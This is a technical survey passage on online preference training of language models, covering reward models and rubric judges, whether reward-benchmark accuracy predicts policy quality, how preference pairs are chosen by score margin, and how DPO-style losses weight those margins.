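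Of the solutions that recent open models use for such tasks, Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) comes closest to the basic loop. It samples two responses from the current policy at a temperature of 0.7, ranks them with a pairwise reward model and applies online DPO. The main disadvantage of pairwise models is the number of comparisons they need, but two responses require only one comparison. *Ministral 3* reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO and was particularly useful against faults such as responses that never end. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used learned reward models of up to 72 billion parameters.

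Other developers have moved to training with rubric judges. Baldo and colleagues cite reports from DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi team as examples. Scorers can also be combined. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one project that used programs for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results than with either alone. Another project in the survey, Writing-Zero, trained a pairwise generative reward model that judges creative writing by written principles.

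Learned preference models are still used partly because rubrics have weaknesses too. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a rubric score depends heavily on the quality of the judge. Baldo and colleagues add that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, whereas a model fitted to people's choices can pick up qualities that nobody has managed to put into words. They also cite a study in which psychiatrists rating language-model responses agreed poorly, even with a shared rubric.

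Human preference data may not be necessary. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) combines pairwise comparisons with a curriculum of rubrics and uses no human preference labels. People preferred the trained model's creative writing to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the method improved on the starting model by 14.6% and beat training with a separate rubric for each prompt. The creative-writing result shows that the method works, but does not establish whether it is better than training on human preferences, because no model trained that way was included in the comparison.

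### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so developers want to predict which reward model will produce the best one. They usually rely on accuracy on a benchmark. The first widely used benchmark was RewardBench, introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). Its main part has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets a prompt right if it gives the better response the higher score, so guessing yields 50%. Later that year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

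Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder and more predictive than the original RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing on them yields 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. A sixth category, Ties, contains questions with many equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether the gap in score between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

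The researchers first tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict results in *best-of-N sampling*, in which a fixed language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, with 16 responses per prompt, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

They then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available model that averaged 54.1 on their tests. These are five of the runs:

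| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the policy's starting model, with two preference datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on the same model, with three passes at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on the same model, with only the Skywork dataset | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built on the same model, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
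| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with two preference datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a bad policy. Above a score of about 50, accuracy made almost no difference among reward models that matched the policy and its training prompts. All nine of these produced policies averaging between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the best scores on the benchmark and in best-of-N sampling, but PPO with it barely improved the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. The researchers repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap. They did not establish its cause, but they found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were initialised from. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward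 model and applying it to one's own policy, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Several later studies also found that a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to how well the policy trained with it will perform. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with each of 13 reward models. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for individual users' preferences, had a weak rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, though this was higher than the 0.03 and 0.14 of two older personalized benchmarks. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, the 72-billion-parameter reward model led to a better policy than the 7-billion-parameter one, with about 3% higher accuracy on a maths competition. However, a higher RewardBench score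 did not reliably lead to a higher Arena-Hard score.

A benchmark can predict a policy's results better when it matches the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares two benchmarks using 17 reward models and policies trained with GRPO. The reward models' accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while their accuracy on the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%.

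A judge's reasons may be more informative than its verdicts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but because it uses bullet points. The researchers compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within a point of each other on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward kept rising. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B had given unsound reasons for 37% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B.

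Across the judges the researchers tested, the quality of the trained policy correlated at 0.38 with plain accuracy on RewardBench 2 and at 0.92 with the share of cases in which the judge gave both a correct verdict and sound reasons. The 0.92 figure comes from only a handful of judges, some of which the researchers had trained specifically to give sound reasons, and another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, decided which reasons were sound. Training a judge on reasons did improve the policy, which averaged 61.7 with a 14-billion-parameter judge trained on both verdicts and reasons and 59.4 with one trained on verdicts alone.

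### Why an accurate scorer can slow training down

PPO and GRPO are *policy-gradient* methods, in which the size of each update depends on how far the scores lie from the expected score. If all the likely responses to a prompt score nearly the same, the policy barely changes, even if the scorer ranks them perfectly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores of responses that the policy writes to one prompt. It equals half the average squared margin between two such responses:

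$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Let $V$ be the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start of training. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, with other factors held constant. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound also applies to the true reward, which the reward model is supposed to measure. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. Because the variance depends on which responses the policy tends to write, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

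To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a large reward model as a substitute for true human preferences. They trained five smaller reward models on different mixtures of pairs from the policy's own responses and pairs from the public UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth scorer by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale.

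| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained half on each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True rewards, squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scorer raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate scorers did. In the first epochs, training on one of the learned reward models even worked better than training directly on the true reward. Across the scorers, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from very few scorers, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so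 the negative correlation shouldn't be read as a general rule.

Accuracy still mattered in further experiments with public reward models. Training with the highest-variance model led to the largest increase in that model's own score, but the model was inaccurate and did not produce the best policy. Longer training on an imperfect reward model can also make the true reward level off or fall.

Shang and colleagues found that accuracy can also mislead because some errors do little harm and a few help. A wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never writes that response. It also usually doesn't matter if a bad response scores too high but still below the policy's average, because training will still make it less likely. An error can help when the policy is much more likely to write a mediocre response than the best one. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a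 mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Training on these true rewards first concentrated the policy on the mediocre response and then stalled. When the researchers lowered the mediocre response's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best response.

The same effect can make partial credit harmful, which is relevant to rubrics. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on prompts with two formatting constraints. When they gave half a point for each constraint, the model sometimes learned only the easier one, but it could learn both when they rewarded only responses that met both. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, either reward scheme tended to work.

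These findings carry over only partly to online DPO. If scores move closer together but keep their order, every chosen and rejected label stays the same, so the basic DPO loss would be unaffected. Low variance could still be a problem if the scores are noisy, because small errors would then reverse many labels. It would also affect any loss that uses the size of the margin between scores.

### Updating the scorer during training

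Training a reward model on the policy's own responses made it more useful in the Pythia experiments, but those responses change as the policy trains. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) therefore update the reward model during training. Training mostly follows the basic loop, but at intervals the researchers select some recent pairs and obtain new *gold* labels for them, which stand in for costly human judgements. They update both the reward model and the policy on these pairs, and the reward model then labels the next batches.

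The gold labels in the D2PO experiments came from programmed reward functions, GPT-4 or a strong reward model, so the method has not yet been tested with human labellers, who are inconsistent. In four synthetic tasks, training began with 1,600 gold labels and added 1,000 to 4,000 more. The reward model supplied another 16 to 32 labels for each gold label added. With the same total number of gold labels, D2PO reached a higher true reward in two tasks than online DPO trained on gold labels alone. In one of these tasks, the goal was to use as many words from a list as possible. In a third task, which rewarded distinct nouns, D2PO reached the maximum reward sooner. The policies in these three tasks had only 125 million parameters.

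New gold labels were crucial for keeping the reward model accurate on new responses. The choice of pairs to label mattered less, because picking those with the smallest reward margins generally worked about as well as picking at random.

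## Choosing pairs and computing their margins

When the policy writes two responses to a prompt, there is only one pair to train on. With more responses, developers need a rule for choosing pairs. Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt, and the reward model scores A at 2.0, B at 1.2, C at 1.0 and D at −0.6. The margin between A and B is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer A to B 69% of the time. The margin between A and D is 2.0 − (−0.6) = 2.6, which implies a preference of 93%. Four responses make six possible pairs:

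| Chosen and rejected | Margin | Implied preference |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 2.6 | 93% |
| B and D | 1.8 | 86% |
| C and D | 1.6 | 83% |
| A and C | 1.0 | 73% |
| A and B | 0.8 | 69% |
| B and C | 0.2 | 55% |

### Four rules for choosing pairs

*Best against worst* pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, as Dong and colleagues did in their three-round recipe. *Best against random* pairs the highest-scoring response with any of the others. *All pairs* keeps every combination, which comes to six pairs for four responses and 120 for 16. A *margin threshold* keeps only the pairs whose margin reaches some minimum. If the implied preferences are right, one can also work out how many labels a person would reverse:

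| Rule | Pairs it keeps | Average margin | Labels a person would reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A–D | 2.6 | 7% |
| Best against random | One of A–B, A–C and A–D | 1.5 | 22% |
| All pairs | All six | 1.3 | 23% |
| Threshold of 1.5 | A–D, B–D and C–D | 2.0 | 13% |

D is the rejected response in all three pairs that pass the threshold of 1.5, so the policy learns what is wrong with D but not how A, B and C differ. With a threshold of 3, no pair passes and the prompt drops out of training.

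Recipes used in practice add further rules for choosing pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe for Japanese models that samples four responses per prompt and has a judge rate most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. When ratings tie, the recipe picks one chosen response at random from those with the highest rating and up to two rejected responses from those with the lowest. It also drops any pair in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep length from determining what the policy learns.

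### Wide margins and narrow margins

The main argument for choosing pairs with wide reward margins is that their labels are more often right. At the start of training, the DPO loss gives every pair the same weight, so each wrong label cancels the effect of a right one. Over many pairs with a margin of 0.8, 31% of the labels would be wrong, leaving 38% of the effect that perfect labels would have. The figure is 86% for a margin of 2.6 and 10% for a margin of 0.2.

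On the other hand, pairs with wide margins may teach the policy obvious distinctions. If D breaks off mid-sentence, the pair A–D teaches the policy to finish its answers, which it may already do nearly every time. B may contain a small factual error of a kind the policy often makes, and only a pair with a narrow margin, such as A–B, would correct it. A high threshold also discards most of the data, including every prompt on which the responses are about equally good.

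Training on near misses may help less than this argument suggests, however. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Qwen2.5 models on code and maths problems, where a program can check whether an answer is wrong. The chosen responses were correct answers from a stronger model, and the rejected responses were wrong answers from either the model itself or a smaller one. The smaller models' wrong answers led to better results for models of every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter model's own wrong answers with those of a 1-billion-parameter model raised its success on coding problems from 59.7% to 63.3%.

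Cai and colleagues suggest that near misses offer little contrast because they are too similar to the correct answer. Their rejected responses came from fixed models, so the result may not hold for online training. But it shows that near misses can be weak training material even when every label is correct.

### Why extreme scores select for errors

A response can get the highest score because it is the best or because the reward model overrated it. Picking the highest score out of many therefore favours responses with large positive errors, and picking the lowest favours responses with large negative ones. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for it, which applies here if a score is the response's true quality plus an independent error and both follow normal distributions. On average, the highest of $n$ scores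 overstates the response's quality by

$$(1-h^2)\,s\,\kappa_n$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real quality, and $\kappa_n$ is the average highest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. This last number is 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.75 for 200.

Suppose $s=1$ and half of the variance is error. The top score then overstates quality by 0.5 with four responses, 0.9 with 16 and 1.4 with 200. The lowest score understates quality by the same amount, so the error in a best-against-worst margin is twice as large. In the running example, the expected real margin between A and D would be 1.3 instead of 2.6, and the preference 79% instead of 93%. If errors are normally distributed, the real margin between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses still grows with the number of responses, so choosing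 the extremes improves the pairs even though it exaggerates their margins.

Reward model errors are more dangerous when very large ones are more common. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses how true quality changes when a system returns the highest-scoring of $N$ responses. If the errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that an extreme score still indicates a good response, and quality keeps rising with $N$. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality. Quality then eventually falls back to that of a random response as $N$ grows. It can fall even lower if the reward model makes its largest errors on bad responses.

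Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem because about half of the responses selected from sets of 64 come from the top 1% of scores. In one simulation, quality fell even though the scorer had a ranking accuracy of 83%. In tests on real responses, with up to 32 per prompt, Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. They looked only at the highest scores, but a preference pair may also use the lowest.

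### Sampling hundreds of responses

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama and two Mistral models with DPO, pairing the responses that the public reward model ArmoRM scored highest and lowest for each prompt. Because of the lowest-scoring responses, performance did not improve steadily when they went from five responses per prompt to 200, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell.

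To find out which pairs worked best, they sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the highest scorer, the lowest scorer, and the responses closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. The highest scorer worked well as the chosen response, but the best rejected response was usually the one two standard deviations below the mean, not the lowest scorer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the responses two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the highest scorer with the lowest. A narrower pairing of the responses two and one standard deviations above the mean gave only 34.6%.

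The best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues see as a possible sign of overfitting. Scoring errors could also be responsible, because the response with the lowest of 200 scores may be a decent one that the reward model scored too low. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

They recommend choosing the best of all the responses and rejecting the worst of a random five. With 400 responses per prompt, this rule reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best response with the worst. Earlier work by another group reached 48.2% by pairing the best with the worst of only five responses. Sampling 80 times as many responses therefore gained about one point on this measure.

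### Thresholds and widths in practice

Pairs can also differ in what the rejected response gets wrong. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The model wrote 32 responses per prompt, and a judge scored each one against a rubric for that prompt, giving up to 3 points per criterion. The chosen response had to meet nearly all the essential criteria, and the rejected one had to fail at least one of them or fall partly short on two. The margin also had to be at least 5 points, so the two responses always differed on more than one criterion. The researchers kept up to four pairs per prompt and used no response more than twice.

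They then changed one rule at a time and tested the trained models on their own benchmark:

| Pairs used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Widest margins | 61.0 |
| Random margins of at least 5 | 60.8 |
| Narrowest margins of at least 5 | 60.0 |
| Widest margins, no limit on reusing a response | 59.3 |
| Widest margins, no rule about essential criteria | 58.4 |

The model scored 59.5 before training. Pairs with wide margins worked best, but only slightly better than random pairs, and the rule about essential criteria made more difference than the width of the margin. In a separate test on three public benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that choosing pairs by outcome alone lowered the model's average from 81.1 to 75.8, while choosing them by rubric raised it to 82.7.

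The most direct test of thresholds comes from Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. They studied Direct Nash Optimization, a method that resembles DPO in rounds but adds a response from a stronger model to each prompt's candidates. In their main recipe, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote five responses, GPT-4o wrote a sixth, and GPT-4o rated all six from 0 to 6. Every response with a rating of 5 or 6 could serve as a chosen response, paired with each response that scored at least two points lower. In a separate set of runs, the researchers varied this threshold from 1 to 5:

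| Threshold | Pairs | Average rating of rejected responses | Win rate against GPT-4o, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The starting model had a win rate of 31.7% in their main evaluation. Raising the threshold from 1 to 5 removed 99% of the pairs without any clear effect on the result. With a batch size of 32, the last row amounts to only about 57 batches. The model may have learned more from each wide-margin pair, or most of the other pairs may have been redundant. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the number of pairs changed along with their margins. Tsai and colleagues also trained only once at each threshold, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

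The experiments didn't include training on unfiltered pairs, so they can't show whether a threshold is better than none, although the original study of the method found that filtering helped. GPT-4o wrote the chosen response in 30% to 38% of the pairs. In another set of runs, removing GPT-4o's responses lowered the win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, so the flat results may not hold when the policy writes both responses. The experiments date from 2024, and GPT-4o served as rater, opponent and final judge.

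### Comparing the reward margin with the implicit margin

A wide reward margin is of little use if the policy has already learned the difference. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that some earlier studies recommended pairs with large reward margins and others recommended pairs with small implicit margins. The two rules often disagree about the same pair. At the optimum of the training objective the two margins are equal, so the researchers use the gap between them to measure how much the policy still has to learn:

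$$M = \big|r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big| - \big|\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\big|$$

Suppose the policy's implicit margin is already 2.4 for A and D but only 0.1 for A and B. Subtracting these from the reward margins gives A–D a score of 2.6 − 2.4 = 0.2 and A–B a score of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. This rule therefore selects A–B over A–D, although A–B has a much smaller reward margin.

The absolute values guard against scoring errors. In one pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, which implies a 99.8% preference for the wrong answer, while the policy's margin was 5.5 in favour of the correct answer. Without absolute values, the gap would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and the rule would favour a mislabelled pair. With them, the gap is only 0.7, below that version's average of about 1.3. When GPT-4 was used to recheck the top 10% of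 pairs under each version, its labels matched the reward model's notably more often for the version with absolute values.

DPO's implicit margin is zero for every pair before training, so it can't rank them. Huang and colleagues therefore used the policy's average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$, as the implicit reward. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on the top 40% of an existing set of pairs, mainly with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Training on these pairs rather than a random 40% raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other. Their rule also did better than choosing pairs by either margin alone.

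The advantage of selecting pairs by the largest gaps rather than the largest reward margins depended on the model. In another experiment, the researchers generated new prompts and used each rule to select 10,000 pairs from the same pool. With DPO, Llama's win rate was 42.8% with the largest gaps and 40.0% with the largest reward margins. For Gemma, the win rates were 63.9% and 63.3%.

### Which comparisons the data contain

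The rules also determine which responses the policy never sees compared. Best against worst keeps only A–D in the running example, so the data contain no comparison of B with C. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study this effect mathematically by asking what a reward model would learn from such pairs. In the simplest case, the chosen response is the best of $N$ and the rejected one is a separate random sample. The learned margin between any two responses $y$ and $y'$ is then approximately

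$$N\,\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of sampled responses that are no better than $y$. The approximation leaves out a term that stays bounded as $N$ grows. The margins for best against random approach this result as $N$ increases.

The formula doesn't measure how much better one response is than another. If $F$ is 70% for B and 60% for C, each extra candidate adds $\log(0.7/0.6)=0.15$ to their learned margin. If B's $F$ rises to 90% because more responses fall between the two, each extra candidate adds 0.41. Pukdee and colleagues call the share of responses that fall between two others their *between mass*. In a safety experiment, they found that the reward model became more accurate when they made low-scoring responses more common before choosing pairs, and less accurate when they made high-scoring responses more common. They suggest mediocre responses help by falling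 between harmful and acceptable ones.

A larger $N$ widens all the learned margins, which makes the correct order easier to learn from a few pairs. But it also concentrates the comparisons on the best responses, and if the best response is paired with the worst, nearly all the data compare the two extremes. In theory, a large $N$ is therefore better when labels are scarce and a small one when they are plentiful. In a synthetic test with more than 130,000 pairs, $N=2$ beat $N=8$ by up to 10 points. With real responses, larger values of $N$ never did worse, but 8,192 pairs with $N=2$ were as good as 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ and required half as many responses. A reward model can supply plentiful labels, so the theory implies a small $N$ for online training. But the theory assumes a judge that makes no errors, and the experiments measured the accuracy of reward models, not the quality of policies.

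### Why the findings differ

"Narrow" means different things in these studies. In Xiao and colleagues' study, the narrow pair that did badly consisted of two of the better responses out of 200. The narrowest pairs in Yu and colleagues' experiment had a 5-point margin and a clear fault in the rejected response, which may be why they did only slightly worse than the widest. In Tsai and colleagues' runs, a low threshold also admitted all the wide pairs, so those runs did not test narrow pairs on their own.

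The studies also held different things constant. Huang and colleagues compared equal numbers of pairs, so any benefit from a better selection rule had to appear in the policy. Raising a threshold improves the labels but shrinks the dataset, and the two effects can cancel out. The theory of between mass leaves out scoring errors, so it can't predict the harm from rejecting a good response that was mistakenly scored low.

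Pairing the best response with the worst can also work well in online training and still fail with 200 responses. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest score is on average 1.0 standard deviation below the mean with four responses, 1.8 below with 16, and 2.7 below with 200. Xiao and colleagues found that two standard deviations below the mean worked best, which is lower than the worst of four or 16 but well above the worst of 200.

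## Training losses that use the margin

Once the reward model has scored a pair, a training loss turns the scores into an update. The basic loop uses the DPO loss, which keeps the order of the two scores but discards the margin between them. Several other losses keep the margin, and their gradients show how they differ. Write $\Delta$ for the reward margin and $\hat\Delta$ for the implicit margin:

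$$\Delta = r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-), \qquad \hat\Delta = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

The quantity in square brackets is the *log-ratio gap*. It is zero before training and grows as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. For a single pair, every loss discussed here has a gradient of the form

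$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,w\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)$$

A positive weight $w$ widens the gap and a negative one narrows it. The losses differ only in how $w$ depends on the two margins.

### How each loss weights a pair

DPO with a *hard label* treats the higher-scoring response as certainly better:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = -\log\sigma(\hat\Delta), \qquad w=\sigma(-\hat\Delta)$$

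A *soft label* replaces that certainty with a probability $p$. The reward margin supplies one through the Bradley–Terry formula, $p=\sigma(\Delta)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p\,\log\sigma(\hat\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\hat\Delta), \qquad w=p-\sigma(\hat\Delta)$$

If the pair A–B from the running example were labelled at random many times, with a 69% probability of preferring A each time, the average gradient of hard-label DPO would equal the soft-label gradient. The basic loop always labels A as the chosen response, so this averaging never happens.

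Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep the hard label but require the implicit margin to exceed an offset $\delta$, which grows with the score difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{offset}} = -\log\sigma(\hat\Delta-\delta), \qquad \delta=\alpha f(\Delta), \qquad w=\sigma(\delta-\hat\Delta)$$

Here $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets its strength. With $\alpha=0$ the loss is plain DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes SimPO in the same form, with a target margin in place of the offset.

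Squared regression makes the reward margin a target for the implicit margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sq}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat\Delta-\Delta)^2, \qquad w=\Delta-\hat\Delta$$

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use this loss without the factor of one half, which doubles every weight.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (RPO), place most of these losses in one framework. They measure the distance between the implicit margin and a scaled reward margin $\eta\Delta$, and each choice of distance gives a different loss. NVIDIA, where they work, had introduced RPO in 2024 to train its Nemotron-4 340B model. That version used the *backward KL* distance, which converts both margins into preference probabilities and takes the KL divergence between them:

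$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bwd}} = \sigma(\eta\Delta)\log\frac{\sigma(\eta\Delta)}{\sigma(\hat\Delta)}+\sigma(-\eta\Delta)\log\frac{\sigma(-\eta\Delta)}{\sigma(-\hat\Delta)}, \qquad w=\sigma(\eta\Delta)-\sigma(\hat\Delta)$$

With $\eta=1$, this weight equals the soft-label weight, because the two losses differ only by a term that does not depend on the policy. Hard-label DPO is the limit in which every reward margin is infinite. IPO, a related method, uses the squared distance with the same fixed target for every pair.

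In the running example, the margin is 0.8 for A–B and 2.6 for A–D. Let $\beta=0.1$ and $\eta=1$, and suppose the policy still equals the reference model, so that $\hat\Delta=0$:

| Loss | Weight for A–B | Weight for A–D | Log-ratio gap at which the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard label | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| DPO, offset equal to the margin | 0.69 | 0.93 | None |
| DPO with soft label, or backward KL | 0.19 | 0.43 | 8 for A–B, 26 for A–D |
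| Squared regression | 0.8 | 2.6 | 8 for A–B, 26 for A–D |

The learning rate can rescale a whole row, so the ratio between the weights in a row matters more than their absolute size. Hard-label DPO gives the two pairs equal weight. Backward KL gives A–D 2.3 times the weight of A–B, and squared regression gives it 3.25 times the weight. The difference between these two losses grows with the margin. If the reward model wrongly scored two responses 10 points apart, the pair's starting weight would be 10 under squared regression, but its weight under backward KL could not exceed 0.5.

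### Where the push ends

Soft-label DPO, backward KL and squared regression all have a weight of zero when the implicit margin equals the reward margin. With $\beta=0.1$, that happens at a log-ratio gap of $0.8/0.1=8$ for A–B and $2.6/0.1=26$ for A–D. At these gaps, the ratio of A's probability to B's is about 3,000 times what it was under the reference model, and the ratio of A's to D's is about 200 billion times what it was. Past these points the weights are negative, so updates narrow the gap.

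Backward KL corrects the policy only weakly when the target margin is wide, because it compares preference probabilities, which barely change at wide margins. If the target gap between A and D is 26, backward KL has a weight of 0.05 at a gap of 20 and −0.05 at a gap of 40. Squared regression has weights of 0.6 and −1.4 at the same gaps.

With a hard label, the weight shrinks but never reaches zero. At a gap of 8, where the margin-matching losses give the pair A–B zero weight, hard-label DPO still gives it a weight of 0.31. An offset only delays the shrinking. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) that the gap goes to infinity at every minimum of the DPO loss, whatever the value of $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ only slows the growth. Their proof assumes that no response occurs in more than one pair and that the policy can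 adjust each response's probability separately.

The DPO loss can also reach its minimum while the chosen response becomes rare, if the rejected one becomes even rarer. Fisch and colleagues show this in a toy model that ignores word order. If the chosen response contains more copies of some words than the rejected one, DPO moves probability towards a response that only repeats the word with the largest surplus.

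Online training rarely repeats a pair exactly, but new pairs often differ in the same way as old ones. If the reward model always scores a slightly warmer tone higher, hard-label DPO keeps pushing the policy towards that tone, even though each margin is tiny.

### Deriving REBEL

The stopping points are not arbitrary. They are the gaps that the optimal policy would have, and Gao and colleagues derive their loss from this fact. REBEL trains in rounds, and each round penalizes distance from the latest policy $\pi_t$ instead of a fixed reference model:

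$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The closed-form solution is the same as for the original objective, with $\pi_t$ in place of the reference model. Solving it for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

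No language model satisfies this equation exactly for every possible response. Gao and colleagues therefore look for the policy that comes closest, measured by squared error. As in DPO, subtracting the same equation for a second response $y'$ cancels $Z(x)$. What remains is an ordinary regression problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{(x,y,y')}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

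In each round, the current policy generates $y$, while $y'$ comes from either the current policy or another source, such as a fixed dataset. The reward model scores both, gradient descent fits $\theta$, and the fitted policy becomes $\pi_{t+1}$. The order of the two responses doesn't matter, since swapping them changes the sign of both margins.

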